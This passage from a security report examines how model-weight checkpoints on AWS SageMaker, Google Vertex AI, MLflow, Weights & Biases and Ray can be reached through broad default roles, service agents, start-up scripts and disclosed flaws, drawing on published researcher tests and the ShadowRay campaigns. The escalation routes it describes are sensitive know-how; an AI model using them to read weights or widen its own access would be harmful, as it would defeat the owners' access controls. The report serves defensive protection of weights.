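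### Test accounts and customers' accounts

Researchers can prove that a route exists by testing it in an account they set up themselves, because AWS applies the same permission rules there as in a customer's account. Such a test cannot show how many customers have the route or whether anyone has used it, and Aqua gives no figures for either. Aqua and SentinelOne both sell software that detects overly broad roles, so they have a commercial reason to publish striking cases. That is a reason to be cautious about how common the problem is, but little reason to doubt that the tests worked.

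Some evidence suggests that the broad roles existed outside test accounts. Aqua says AWS emailed affected customers that they needed to narrow the permissions of their existing default roles. Aqua does not say how many customers AWS emailed.

Companies with valuable weights may be less likely than others to have used quick setup. Palo Alto Networks' *Securing Amazon SageMaker* (2024) notes that quick setup is not recommended for enterprise production use, and that SageMaker's alternative setup, for organizations, offers more restricted options based on each type of user's needs. Quick setup is a more natural choice for a team's first experiment, but the team may keep the same role once the account holds something worth stealing.

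### What AWS changed

AWS narrowed its defaults after Aqua reported them:

| AWS service | Earlier default or advice | Change |
|---|---|---|
| SageMaker | Role could read and write every bucket | Role's storage access narrowed to buckets created during setup |
| Glue | Role had `AmazonS3FullAccess` | New roles receive fewer permissions |
| EMR (large-scale data processing) | Role had `AmazonS3FullAccess` | Role's storage access narrowed to the bucket chosen during setup |
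| Lightsail (simplified hosting) | Documentation told some users to attach `AmazonS3FullAccess` | Documentation recommends a bucket with a narrower policy |

Aqua's finding was about quick setup itself, so the SageMaker correction should cover quick setup. The European quick-setup guide still listed `AmazonS3FullAccess` in June 2026, but it is probably out of date unless AWS's European cloud has a different default.

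AWS told the press that SageMaker, Glue and EMR were "operating as expected" and that it had resolved the issue by modifying the policies for default roles (The Hacker News, *AWS Default IAM Roles*, 2025). These claims are compatible because the services were following policies that were too permissive. But changing the defaults did not fix the roles that customers already had.

SentinelOne confirms that the narrower storage permissions apply only to newly created roles. It tested a role with the earlier permissions and, from a notebook, downloaded files from another SageMaker domain's bucket and records of the account's infrastructure from a production bucket. Keeping each project's checkpoints in a separate domain would not have protected them from such a role.

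### What a new role can still reach

Even a newly created role may be able to make the changes Aqua demonstrated. SageMaker's default role also has `AmazonSageMakerFullAccess`, and the Glue buckets in Aqua's test match that policy's "aws-glue" naming rule. As the policies are written, the 2025 correction stops a new role from directly reading a bucket called `frontier-weights`, but it does not protect the Glue scripts. If a Glue job's identity can read the checkpoints, a new role could still reach them indirectly by changing that job's script. Aqua does not report repeating its test with a new role.

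The same managed policy covers some stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys. SentinelOne tried to open three from a notebook:

- AWS refused access to one whose name and tags did not match the policy.
- The notebook could read one whose name began with "AmazonSageMaker-", although it belonged to another domain.
- It could also read one with a "SageMaker" tag set to "true".

A checkpoint bucket that the notebook's role cannot read is still exposed if one of the readable secrets contains a key to it.

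SentinelOne's notebook could also download container images (the packaged software that cloud machines use to start programs) from any repository in the account. One image contained a database username and password. Some companies include a model's weights in the image for the server that runs it, so they have to protect that copy of the weights too.

The managed policy's permission to pass roles creates a more direct route. Palo Alto Networks found that a notebook user in one SageMaker domain could create a new notebook under another domain's execution role, and so access that domain's data and models. The policy bars its holder from modifying domains, user profiles and shared spaces, but does not restrict standalone notebooks in the same way. AWS's April 2026 description of the policy still includes the role-passing permission.

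This also weakens the correction to the storage defaults. Suppose an account has one quick-setup role from 2024 that can read every bucket, and 20 newer roles that cannot. If the newer roles have the managed policy, a notebook running under any of them could start another notebook under the old role. The company would have to find and fix the old role before the narrower defaults protected its checkpoints.

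Customers can override the managed policy's role-passing permission. AWS's *How to use the PassRole permission with IAM roles* describes organization-wide rules that stop people from passing a protected group of roles unless they belong to an approved team. A company could put the roles that read checkpoints in that group and still let researchers pass ordinary ones. Only an approved team or system could then start jobs that need the checkpoints.

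Amazon told Palo Alto Networks, in a response printed in the same analysis, that customers can avoid these weaknesses by following Amazon's guidance. That is a reasonable answer for a company with staff to design its roles, but it is less useful to a small research team that chose quick setup to avoid that work.

### Ray's default AWS role

Ray, an open-source framework that spreads machine-learning work across many machines, has a similar default. Aqua found that Ray's code automatically created an AWS role with `AmazonS3FullAccess`, so an attacker who took over one of Ray's machines could read every bucket in the account. Aqua tried to contact the project's security team but had received no response when it published its findings.

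Ray does not appear to have changed this default since. A January 2026 version of Ray's guide to running on AWS still gives its machines full permissions for storage and for EC2, AWS's service for renting cloud machines, and describes this as a good default for trying out Ray. Documentation can lag behind software, so the latest code may differ.

A company can replace the default by naming its own role in Ray's configuration file, or a role for each type of machine. The guide mentions that worker machines may need to write checkpoints to a bucket, which is a reason to give them access to that bucket but not to let them read all the others.

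SageMaker and Ray differ mainly in who can correct the default permissions. AWS could change what its own setup process grants, but Ray's code defines the role that Ray creates. AWS's 2025 changes therefore do not narrow that role's permissions, even though it exists in an AWS account.

### Start-up scripts and the role-passing check

AWS says it checks whether a user may pass a role when the user creates a resource, such as a notebook, with a role or gives an existing resource a new one. For most services, according to AWS's user guide, the user passes the role once, during setup, and the service can then use it repeatedly.

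*Privilege escalation with SageMaker and there's more hiding in execution roles* (Grzelak, 2025) describes a test by the security company Plerion that used a notebook's start-up script, which SageMaker runs whenever the notebook starts. A person who can change the script and manage the notebook can run code under the notebook's execution role. AWS checks whether a person has the right to pass a role when the role is assigned to the notebook. It does not check again when someone changes the script, because the role stays the same.

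Grzelak's sample script reported which identity it was running under and did not read any stored files. The result still shows that the script could read checkpoints if the role can.

The people with this access may not be researchers. A platform engineer might maintain start-up scripts that install software for a whole team without needing to see the team's models. Removing the engineer's permission to pass roles would not help. In the illustrative company, where 84 people could reach the weights, six such engineers from outside the existing groups would raise the total to 90.

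Grzelak had found the same pattern on EC2 machines in 2016. Someone who could change a machine's start-up instructions and restart it gained the access granted to the machine's role. He names Lambda, AWS's service for running small programs on demand, as another example, because users can change a program's code after setup. He suspects that SageMaker Studio has the same weakness but presents no test of it.

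The EC2 version also matters for Ray's default role, whose full EC2 permissions include the right to change and restart other machines in the account. If a company removed only the storage permission from Ray's role, the role could still give indirect access to the checkpoints through any EC2 machine whose own role can read them.

Grzelak was unsure whether to call the notebook finding a vulnerability and described it as a side effect of the platform's design. AWS confirms the access in a warning about start-up scripts in its documentation from August 2026.

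AWS leaves customers to control this access and recommends four measures:

- Let only trusted administrators change start-up scripts.
- Give the notebook's role only the permissions that its work requires.
- Require approval for script changes in production.
- Review the scripts' logs for unexpected activity.

SageMaker lets a company turn off administrator rights for a notebook's users, but this does not solve the problem because the scripts keep those rights.

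The first and third measures would cause researchers little disruption if their start-up scripts seldom change. Researchers could still edit and run code inside their notebooks. Narrowing the notebook's role is more disruptive because it affects every file researchers open from the notebook, but it also limits what a changed script can read.

AWS does not create a separate log entry when someone passes a role, so a reviewer has to look at the entry for the resource that received it. Changing a script later does not involve passing a role, so log reviews need to cover script changes too. Grzelak suggests looking for changes by identities that do not normally manage the notebook.

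Security software can also inspect the scripts themselves. Elastic's *AWS SageMaker Notebook Lifecycle Configuration With Suspicious Script Content* describes a rule that detects signs such as attempts to collect credentials or open a remote connection. Elastic evidently considers the route worth monitoring, but the rule is not evidence that attackers commonly use it. The rule is also a poor substitute for approving changes in advance, because a script that reads a checkpoint with the role's ordinary permissions may not contain any of these signs.

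## Researchers' tests of Google Vertex AI service agents

Between 2024 and 2026, researchers at two security companies reported six ways to reach stored data through identities that Google manages on Vertex AI. Some gave access to buckets where a customer might keep its checkpoints, and others to copies of the customer's deployed models. Google creates the default identities on Vertex AI and chooses their initial permissions, so customers depend on Google to respond to such findings more than SageMaker customers depend on Amazon. A SageMaker customer owns the role that a notebook runs under and can rewrite it.

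### Where Vertex AI keeps a model

A company that trains models on Vertex AI normally keeps its checkpoints in buckets in its own Google Cloud project. When it deploys a model, Google copies the model's files to a tenant project, a separate project that Google owns and uses to run the service for that customer. The company's bucket policies do not cover this copy.

Custom training jobs and AI agents also run in Google's tenant projects. They need the customer's data, so by default they run under service agents that have permissions in the customer's project. Code running in a tenant project can therefore read files in the customer's project.

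Google's own security team had already found flaws in Vertex AI. Venables (2024), then Google Cloud's security chief, wrote in *Cloud CISO Perspectives* that the company assigned the team to the platform before launching its Gemini models in 2023. The team fixed the flaws, then found similar ones in the fine-tuning system of another large cloud provider, which Venables does not name.

### A training job with access to every bucket

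In November 2024, *ModeLeak*, by Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, described two flaws that Google has since fixed. Palo Alto Networks also analyzed SageMaker's role-passing permission.

Unit 42 began its first test with only the permission to create a custom job, a training job that runs the customer's own code. The code ran under the Custom Code Service Agent, the default identity for such jobs. This agent could create buckets in the customer's project and read, write to or delete any bucket there. It could also read every table in BigQuery.

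In effect, anyone with permission to create a job could act as the service agent. A reviewer who searched only for permissions with "service account" in their names would have missed this one. A researcher given access to one bucket of test data and, separately, permission to start training jobs could have read every checkpoint in the project.

### Copying deployed models and adapters

In the other *ModeLeak* test, Unit 42 deployed a model it had altered to run its own code. An outside attacker could publish such a model and wait for a company to deploy it, as in Aqua's SageMaker test.

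The code ran under the default account for prediction containers. This account had read-only access, and Unit 42's attempts to create, change or delete anything failed. Read access was still enough for Unit 42 to copy the container images of every model deployed from the project, including other teams' models, and then the model files from buckets in the tenant project.

Some of these files were adapters. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that fine-tuning produces while leaving the base model's own weights unchanged. In a common method called low-rank adaptation, the adapter for a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights consists of two much thinner grids. If each has 4,096 by 16 weights, the sizes are:

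- Base model's grid: 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 weights
- Adapter: 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 weights

The adapter is less than 1 percent of the size of the grid it modifies. Unit 42 does not say which method produced the adapters it copied, but one this small would be much harder to notice in transfer records than a full checkpoint. RAND's argument that the size of frontier models makes copying easier to monitor does not apply to a file this small.

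A thief who copies an adapter also needs the base model's weights to run the customer's fine-tuned model independently. Those weights are already available if the base model is public, but not if only Google holds them. Unit 42 reports copying adapters but not base weights. It argues that adapters could also expose sensitive information from the fine-tuning data, which is plausible, but its test did not try to extract any.

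Google's console let users export some kinds of model but disabled the export button for fine-tuned language models. This did not protect the adapter files, which were still in a bucket in the tenant project. The prediction container's account had permission to read that bucket, and the storage service checks a program's permissions regardless of what the console shows.

Unit 42 does not describe how Google fixed either flaw.

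### The prediction account in 2026

Later research suggests that Google's 2024 fix did not permanently separate deployed models from one another. Unit 42's *Pickle in the Middle*, published in June 2026, found that code running under the same default prediction account could read files from other deployments in the tenant project, including a complete model with its trained weights. Unit 42 does not say whether this access survived the 2024 fix or returned later.

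Unit 42 reached the account through a flaw in Google's Python software development kit (SDK), which developers use to upload models to Vertex AI. If a developer did not choose a storage bucket, the SDK used one with a predictable name and did not check who owned it. An outsider with no access to the customer's project could therefore receive the upload and tamper with the model before Vertex AI retrieved it. Code that the outsider added to the model ran when the customer deployed it.

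The flaw let the outsider receive the uploaded model directly, without any permission in the customer's project. After deployment, the prediction account also gave the outsider access to other stored models.

The attack worked only if the developer relied on the default bucket and that bucket did not yet exist. The bucket is often missing when a project is new to Vertex AI in a region (The Hacker News, 2026). Companies that specified their own bucket for each upload were not exposed.

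Unit 42 reported the flaw on 5 March 2026, and Google gave it the highest severity rating. Google made the bucket names unpredictable in version 1.144.0 on 31 March and added an ownership check in version 1.148.0 on 15 April. Customers run the kit themselves, so they have to update their own copies. Old notebook images and automated pipelines may still contain a vulnerable version.

Both fixes concern where uploads go. Unit 42 reports no change to what the prediction account can read, so a harmful model introduced another way might still gain access to other models. Google Cloud lets customers attach a custom service account to a deployed model, which should help, but Unit 42 does not report testing one.

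### From Viewer to administrator on a Ray cluster

In *Double Agent*, written for the security company XM Cyber, Shparaga and Hasson (January 2026) examined Google's managed version of Ray. They found that Google automatically attached the Custom Code Service Agent to a cluster's head node, the machine that coordinates the others. Unit 42's 2024 training-job test involved the same service agent.

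A person with the Vertex AI Viewer role, which is meant to be read-only, could open a root shell on the head node from Google's console and get the service agent's token. With that token, they could read and write storage buckets, logs and BigQuery data.

The token did have one useful limit. Google Cloud makes two checks when a program uses a token like this one:

- The identity must have permission for the action.
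- The token's scope, a list of the services it can be used with, must cover the request.

The service agent had permission to obtain credentials for other service identities, but Google Cloud refused its requests for them because the token's scope did not cover identity operations. The agent's permissions and the token's scope both allowed storage requests.

In the permission graph, the scope removed the edges from the service agent to other identities but left its edges to the buckets. This would help protect checkpoints in a bucket that only another identity could read, but not checkpoints that the service agent can read itself. Someone could also use the agent's write access to replace a checkpoint with a harmful one.

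Organizations often give read-only roles to people who have no reason to handle weights, such as managers or auditors. If the illustrative company used Google Cloud and 30 people outside its existing groups had the Viewer role, a single Ray cluster with the default service agent could raise the number of people who can reach the weights from 84 to 114, without any change to the bucket's policy.

Google told Shparaga and Hasson that the service was "working as intended". It also passed their report to the product team, which would decide whether a fix was needed. XM Cyber had added no update to its account by August 2026.

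Google's documentation does not make clear whether the route is still open. Google Cloud's *Create a Ray cluster on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, a guide from mid-2026, still describes a custom account as optional. It says only people with at least the platform's User role can access a cluster through its public endpoint (internet address). That would exclude someone with only the Viewer role, but the guide does not say whether the rule applies to the command window in the console.

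Google does not automatically upgrade existing clusters, because this could interrupt running work. It advises customers to delete and recreate them at least every 30 days. A cluster kept running for months could miss security changes that new clusters receive, including any change Google has made to the default.

Shparaga and Hasson recommend limiting the two permissions behind the finding to people who need computing access. These permissions let people list clusters and see their details, so some staff would lose a convenient way to check on them. Training jobs would run as before.

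A custom account would instead limit what the cluster can read. Google Cloud also requires users to have permission to act as the custom account before they can run work under it on a Ray cluster. Someone with only the Viewer role should lack that permission, although Shparaga and Hasson do not report trying the command window on a cluster with a custom account.

### AI agents that could read every bucket

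Vertex AI's Agent Engine hosts AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses which software tools to use. A customer-support agent doesn't need model checkpoints, but its default identity may be able to read them if the agent runs in the same project as a training team.

Shparaga and Hasson showed that a person with permission to update an existing agent could use the agent's identity by adding code to one of its tools. Agents in a project share this identity, the Reasoning Engine Service Agent, by default. It could read users' chats, the agents' stored memories and files in storage buckets. The person making the update needed no storage permission.

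Unit 42's *Double Agents*, published on 31 March 2026, tested the same service agent by deploying a new agent with a harmful tool. The service agent's credentials could list and read every bucket in the customer's project. Both teams found the same four storage permissions, and Unit 42 notes that Google's own documentation listed them, so there is little reason to doubt that the default access was this broad.

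Unit 42 wrote the harmful tool itself, so the test does not show that an outsider could get an ordinary agent's credentials just by sending it a message. The more direct risk is a tool from an untrustworthy source, or an employee who can change an agent but should not see the weights.

The scopes had the opposite effect from those on the Ray cluster. They covered Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive, and customers could not edit the scopes. But the service agent had no permission by default to open a company's data in those services, so the scopes alone gave no access to that data. The agent had both the scope and the permission for storage.

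SecurityWeek reported that Google responded by revising its documentation to explain which identities Vertex AI uses and by advising customers to replace the default service agent with a custom account. The revised documentation does not remove any access to checkpoints in a company's project. The company still has to create the custom account, give it the right permissions and assign it to its agents.

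Google has also changed how developers deploy agents, so Unit 42's original code may no longer work. Unit 42 does not say that the service agent lost its storage access.

Google Cloud's *Set up the environment* recommends giving each agent its own identity, a newer option with considerably narrower access. The feature was still in preview (an early release) when Google wrote the guide. According to Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime*, such an agent can by default use its own logs, metrics, sessions, memories and sandboxes, and can call models. The list does not include the customer's storage buckets. Google Cloud also says that other identities cannot impersonate an agent identity, and that developers cannot create long-lived keys for it.

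The set-up guide still lists the shared service agent as the default identity for anyone who does not choose another. The guide uses the product's older name, Agent Engine, so Google may have changed the default since it was written.

### The six tests compared

The table lists what a person needed at the start of each test and what the resulting identity could reach.

| Test | Starting permission | Identity gained | Data reached | Google's response |
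|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training job, 2024 | Create a custom job | Custom Code Service Agent | Every bucket in the project, read and write | Fixed |
| Deployed model, 2024 | None for the model's author, if a customer deploys the model | Default prediction account | Other deployed models and adapters, read only | Fixed |
| Ray cluster, January 2026 | Vertex AI Viewer role | Custom Code Service Agent | Storage buckets, read and write | "Working as intended"; passed to the product team |
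| Updated AI agent, January 2026 | Update an existing agent | Reasoning Engine Service Agent | Storage buckets, chats and memories | "Working as intended"; passed to the product team |
| New AI agent, March 2026 | Deploy an agent | Reasoning Engine Service Agent | Every bucket in the project, read only | Revised documentation; advised a custom account |
| Model upload, June 2026 | None in the customer's project | Default prediction account | The uploaded model and other deployed models | Fixed in version 1.148.0 |

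Google fixed the training-job flaw in 2024 but continued to attach the same service agent, which had broad storage access, to customers' machines. In 2026, the agent could still read and write storage from a Ray cluster.

The tests were demonstrations, and none of the reports describes a real theft of weights. Like Aqua, XM Cyber and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, and neither says how many customers had checkpoints that these identities could access.

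### The argument over broad defaults

Google's replies do not defend broad defaults in detail, but they have a reasonable practical justification. Vertex AI cannot determine in advance which bucket a new job will need. If the default identity had no storage access, a researcher's first job would fail until an administrator granted it.

Broad access can grow as people fix ordinary permission errors. In *PERMISSION_DENIED*, a post on Google's developer forum, oumaima described an agent that could not call another Google service and asked how to find which identity it was using. Another user suggested granting the missing permission to the Reasoning Engine Service Agent. That would probably have solved the problem, but it would also have given the permission to every other agent that used the shared identity.

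Google can also point out that customers can use custom accounts instead of the default, as its documentation recommends when jobs need less access. On this view, a company with valuable weights should replace the default account.

The researchers object to making customers replace the default identity themselves. Ofir Shaty of Unit 42 told The Hacker News (2026) that granting agents broad permissions by default is "a dangerous security flaw by design". Customers have to know that the default identity exists and what it can read before they can decide to replace it. Google rewrote its documentation after Unit 42's report, which suggests that the earlier version had not made this clear enough.

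Google's position is most persuasive when the permission a user starts with obviously involves running code. Someone who can create a training job needs to run code and read data, so a company should expect to trust that person with at least some of the project's files. If everyone in the project is allowed to see all of its data, the broad default gives few additional people access to the weights.

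The Ray finding is much harder to defend. A customer assigning a read-only role could not reasonably have predicted that its holder could get administrator access to a machine and change stored files, even if "working as intended" accurately describes how Google built the service. Google also requires at least the User role for the public endpoint, which implies that Viewers should not be able to run work on the cluster.

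Broad default permissions are also harder to justify when several teams share a project. An evaluation team might load public models in the same project where another team keeps unreleased checkpoints. Unit 42 recommends separating development and test environments from production. This should limit the damage because Google creates these service agents separately for each project, but a job that needs a checkpoint from another project would then need separate permission.

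Custom accounts also work only if researchers remember to attach them, because a job without one still runs with the service agent's broad access. If the default access were narrow, the job would fail and the researcher would notice the mistake. For a project that holds valuable weights, a failed job usually does less harm than one that runs with broad access.

The default permissions of Google's new agent identities are narrow but still useful, since an agent can run and keep its own records before anyone gives it access to a bucket. However, Google Cloud does not list custom training jobs or Ray clusters, the kinds of work most likely to need checkpoints, among the services that support these identities.

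## Access held by orchestrators, experiment trackers and evaluation harnesses

Research teams also run their own software on cloud platforms, and this software can give people access to checkpoints that doesn't appear in any cloud permission list. An experiment tracker may pass a model file to anyone with a login. An orchestrator, the program that starts jobs on a cluster, may run every researcher's code under one shared identity. Flaws in two widely used open-source programs, the tracker MLflow and the orchestrator Ray, have exposed model files and credentials, and attackers have been taking over Ray clusters since 2023.

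### How MLflow fetches files for its users

MLflow uses the term "artifacts" for the files that a training run produces, including model weights. By default, an MLflow server uses what its documentation calls proxied access. When a researcher's program requests a file, the server reads it from the storage bucket under its own identity and sends it back. The company sets up storage credentials once, on the server, so researchers' laptops need none.

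According to MLflow's *Artifact Stores*, everyone who can use the server in this mode can get any file that the server's role can open. A company can add logins and per-experiment permissions, but the tracker enforces these itself, so the cloud platform's analysis tools cannot detect them.

This changes the count at the illustrative company, where 84 people could reach the weights. Only four of them could run code as the tracker, and removing its read access would have shut out just two. Suppose those 84 people and 36 others, who only look at charts, have tracker logins. If the server returns any file to any user, all 120 can reach the weights. Removing the tracker's read access would now shut out 38 people, more than removing any other single entry in the bucket's policy.

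Relaying large checkpoints puts load on a server, and slow transfers can time out. MLflow can instead issue a signed link, a temporary web address for downloading a file directly from the bucket. Version 3.15.0 introduced these downloads for Amazon S3. Anyone who has the link can use it until it expires, by default after 300 seconds. The link relies on the server's permissions, so the server's identity still needs read access to the checkpoints.

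A company can also turn proxying off, so that researchers' programs read and write the bucket with their own credentials. MLflow's maintainers acknowledge that this may be poor security practice, but it avoids the extra load. The server may still need read access, because it signs the links when someone downloads a file from S3 through the tracker's web page.

After a switch back to proxied access, only new experiments go through the server. Old experiments keep their direct storage addresses, so researchers could lose access to checkpoints from earlier runs if a company removed the storage keys from laptops on the day of the switch.

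### Trackers that store only a pointer

Weights & Biases, a commercial tracker, uploads files to its own servers by default, so the customer's bucket policy does not control who can read that copy. A customer can instead create a reference artifact, which records a file's address, size and checksum (a short code for detecting changes) and leaves the file in the customer's storage. For sensitive datasets that cannot go into a shared service, Weights & Biases suggests either this method or a dedicated installation.

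The choice between copying checkpoints into a tracker and storing pointers to them can affect every checkpoint in a run. NVIDIA's *Artifact Lineage & W&B Integration* describes a training pipeline for its Nemotron models that registers each checkpoint as a Weights & Biases artifact. Other trackers also offer pointers. Hugging Face's *Trackio documentation* recommends them for data that is too large to copy or is already in lasting storage.

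Storing a pointer to a file takes the tracker out of the download route. When someone downloads the file, the Weights & Biases software looks for credentials in the same places as the cloud provider's own tools. On a laptop, it will usually find the researcher's own credentials. In a cloud notebook, it will normally find the notebook's execution role, so all 60 notebook users at the illustrative company would still read the checkpoints under one identity.

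Pointers also limit how narrowly the company can set read permissions. After a job overwrites a checkpoint, an old pointer works only if the bucket keeps earlier versions, which is why Weights & Biases recommends turning versioning on. AWS has a separate permission for reading earlier versions of a file, and a role without it could open the latest checkpoint but not reproduce last month's evaluation.

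| Design | Identity that opens the storage | What a user needs | What someone who takes over the tracker can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLflow, proxied | Server's | Access to the tracker | Every file the server can read |
| MLflow, signed links | Server's, through the link | Access to the tracker, or a valid link | Every file the server can read |
| MLflow, direct | User's or job's | Access to the tracker and storage credentials | File addresses, and files if the server can sign links |
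| Weights & Biases, default | The tracker's own | Access to the tracker | Uploaded copies |
| Weights & Biases, reference | User's or job's | Access to the tracker and storage credentials | File addresses, sizes and checksums |

Proxied access makes most sense for a team whose researchers would otherwise keep long-lived storage keys on their laptops. One server is easier to patch and monitor than 60 laptops, and the company can cut off a user without replacing a key. A pointer is usually safer for a company's most valuable weights, because many people need a tracker's charts but few need the model. The pointer approach depends on the company giving jobs and researchers their own narrowly scoped identities.

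### Flaws in MLflow

Several flaws disclosed in 2026 show how an MLflow server can fail to protect the files behind it. OSV's *CVE-2026-33866* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes one that exposed saved models. The server did not check permissions on one of its download addresses, a real case of the confused-deputy problem, so a user with no rights to an experiment could download the models saved in it.

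OSV's *CVE-2026-2614* (2026) describes a flaw that let a stranger read any file on the server's disk without logging in. This could expose the models themselves if the server kept artifacts on its disk, as MLflow does by default. If the artifacts were in a bucket instead, an attacker could read a storage key saved in a file and use it to open the bucket. A server that got temporary credentials from the cloud's metadata service would have no such key file.

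Zero Day Initiative's *MLflow Tracking Server Artifact Handler Directory Traversal Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) reports the most serious outcome. The flaw let a stranger run code under the server's account on its machine. On a cloud machine, that code could normally read every checkpoint that the machine's attached identity could read.

Two other flaws listed by OSV did not expose model files directly. *CVE-2026-2651* let one user replace another's artifacts, for instance with a harmful model, on a server with proxied access. *CVE-2026-2652* left parts of the server open to people who had not logged in, even when the company had turned logins on, so they could submit jobs and read the results.

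| Flaw | Affected MLflow versions | Who could use it | What it gave them |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-33866 | Up to 3.10.1 | Users without rights to the experiment | Model files |
| CVE-2026-2614 | Up to 3.9.0 | Anyone who could connect | Files on the server, including any saved keys |
| Artifact-handler flaw | Those without the maintainers' update | Anyone who could connect | The server's own access |
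| CVE-2026-2651 | Fixed in 3.10.0 | Any user | Power to overwrite other users' files |
| CVE-2026-2652 | Up to 3.9.0 | Anyone who could connect | Server jobs and their results |

Upgrading to 3.10.0 fixed the file-reading and overwriting flaws but left companies vulnerable to CVE-2026-33866, the flaw that exposed models most directly. All five entries describe what an attacker could have done and are not evidence that anyone stole a model.

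### Who can run code on a shared cluster

Ray does not distinguish between a cluster's users. According to Ray's *Security*, anyone who can connect to the cluster's job service or dashboard (its control page) can run any code on the cluster. *Security* also says that Ray does not differentiate between "a tuning experiment, a rootkit install, or an S3 bucket inspection".

Jobs on a Ray cluster normally share the cloud identity attached to its machines, such as the broad role Ray creates by default on AWS. If an evaluation team shares a cluster with a pre-training team whose jobs need access to a checkpoint bucket, the evaluation team's code can read that bucket too. Ray does not try to isolate jobs from each other. Its maintainers advise running separate clusters for work that must be isolated, which probably means some expensive processors sit idle on one cluster while jobs wait on another.

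Since version 2.52.0, Ray has offered token authentication, in which every machine and user of a cluster shares one secret token. The token does not expire and stays the same for as long as the cluster runs. Because everyone uses the same token, it cannot show which researcher submitted a job. To revoke one person's access, the company has to restart the cluster with a new token, which would interrupt any training run in progress, and then give the new token to everyone else.

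Other orchestrators divide access differently. The table describes common set-ups.

| Orchestrator | Who can submit code | Identity the code uses | Do jobs share it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ray | Anyone who can connect and has any required token | The machines' cloud identity | Yes |
| Kubernetes | Anyone allowed to start jobs in a namespace (a section of the cluster) | A service account named in the job's settings | Often, within a namespace |
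| Kubeflow | Members of a project's namespace | The namespace's service account | Usually, within a project |
| Slurm | People with an account on the cluster | The user's own account for shared files; the machines' identity for cloud storage | For cloud storage, yes |

Kubernetes, a system for running programs on clusters, can link each service account to a different cloud identity. This allows much narrower access than Ray does, but someone who can start jobs in a namespace can usually choose any service account there. Two projects therefore need separate namespaces as well as separate accounts. The namespace is generally also the boundary in Kubeflow, a set of machine-learning tools that runs on Kubernetes.

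Stored keys can weaken that boundary. Argo Workflows, another tool for running jobs on Kubernetes, can read a bucket's key from a Kubernetes "secret" named in each workflow's settings. Anyone who can run a job that uses the secret can use the key, much as with Azure's stored key.

Slurm, which is common on research supercomputers, runs each job under the account of the person who submitted it. If checkpoints are on a shared file system, file permissions can stop one team's jobs from reading another's models. If they are in a bucket, a job may instead use the machine's cloud identity, which it shares with other users' jobs. Moving checkpoints from a file system to a bucket can therefore remove the separation between users that file permissions provided.

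### ShadowRay

Security researchers warned about Ray's missing login in 2023. The security company Bishop Fox (2023) reported three flaws in versions 2.6.3 and 2.8.0. According to Dark Reading's *Critical Vulns Found in Ray Open Source Framework for AI/ML Workloads*, the flaws could give an attacker any file stored in a cluster and, on AWS, highly privileged credentials. Version 2.8.1 fixed two of the three but did not add a login.

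Attackers were already exploiting the gap in the first ShadowRay campaign, which ran from September 2023 to March 2024 according to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attack methods. Oligo Security, which discovered and named the campaign, found hundreds of compromised clusters. The attackers mainly used them to mine cryptocurrency.

Job histories on the clusters showed that the attackers had copied files of hashed passwords. Oligo found that they could also get database passwords, login keys for other machines and access to cloud accounts. Some clusters held Hugging Face tokens, which the attackers could have used to open private model repositories and overwrite the models in them. Oligo described model theft as possible but presented no case of it.

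Estimates of the number of exposed Ray servers differ widely. Oligo wrote of thousands, while Censys' *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (2024) counted 315 affected hosts worldwide. The companies may have used different definitions and scanning methods, and neither figure measures how many clusters could read valuable weights.

In *ShadowRay 2.0*, Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) described a new, larger campaign of these attacks, which Oligo identified in November 2025 and which may have begun in September 2024. They counted more than 200,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, but some were decoys set up to attract attackers, so the number of real clusters was lower.

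This time the attackers took the username and password for a database used by a live application. They also searched for AWS credentials, and Oligo found cloud credentials on compromised machines. Some of the machines held the weights of private models. One server was connected to a network drive with 240 GB of compressed source code, models and datasets. For comparison, a 70-billion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up 140 GB.

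Lumelsky and Elbaz write that the attackers could have stolen these models, but they do not show that anyone copied them. The 2025 campaign is stronger evidence than a permission test in a researcher's own account, because real attackers controlled machines where companies kept their weights and would have needed no further access to take them. The attackers appear to have cared more about the processors than the models.

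### The argument over Ray's missing login

In *Update on Ray CVEs* (November 2023), Ray's main developer, Anyscale, argued that Ray exists to run whatever code its users send, so its security boundary has to be outside the cluster. By this reasoning, someone who could already send requests to the dashboard gained nothing from a flaw that let them run code. Anyscale also feared that users would rely on a login and neglect the network around the cluster, but it conceded that "reasonable minds can differ" and promised to add a login.

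Saglam (2025), writing for Anyscale in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, acknowledged that before version 2.52.0, anyone with network access to the Ray dashboard could use the cluster. The US government's National Vulnerability Database records the missing login as *CVE-2023-48022* and still marks the flaw as disputed. The record names versions 2.6.3 and 2.8.0, but later versions before 2.52.0 had no login either.

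Login was optional in that version, and the security company VulnCheck recorded this default as a new flaw. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-34351*, the CVE Program rejected the record because of Anyscale's stated security model. The developers have since turned login on by default, first for clusters on a user's own machine in Ray 2.59 and then for all clusters in version 2.61.

Anyscale is right that a login does little to restrict people who are supposed to run code, but its position fits less well with how people use Ray. Oligo Security found that Ray's Kubernetes deployment guide encouraged settings that could expose the dashboard, and that some security scanners ignore disputed flaws. A company could therefore expose its dashboard by following the guide and get no warning from a scan.

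An attack can still get into a trusted network through the browser of a researcher already inside it. In August 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency confirmed that attackers were using a different Ray flaw and gave federal agencies three days to fix it (The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch*). Ray versions before 2.52.0 had weak protection against browser-based attacks, according to Paganini (2026), in *U.S. CISA adds a Ray-Project Ray flaw*.

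Some vendors now build protection around Ray. Red Hat says version 3.0 of OpenShift AI, its machine-learning platform, automatically adds network isolation and access controls to each Ray cluster. These should prevent the kind of open access that made ShadowRay possible. They do not separate researchers whose jobs share a cluster, so the company using the cluster still has to decide which checkpoints its identity can read.

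### How evaluation harnesses load models

An evaluation harness needs read access to checkpoints only if it loads the model itself. EleutherAI's Language Model Evaluation Harness, a widely used open-source program, can either load weight files onto the machine where it runs or send questions to a model already running on a server.

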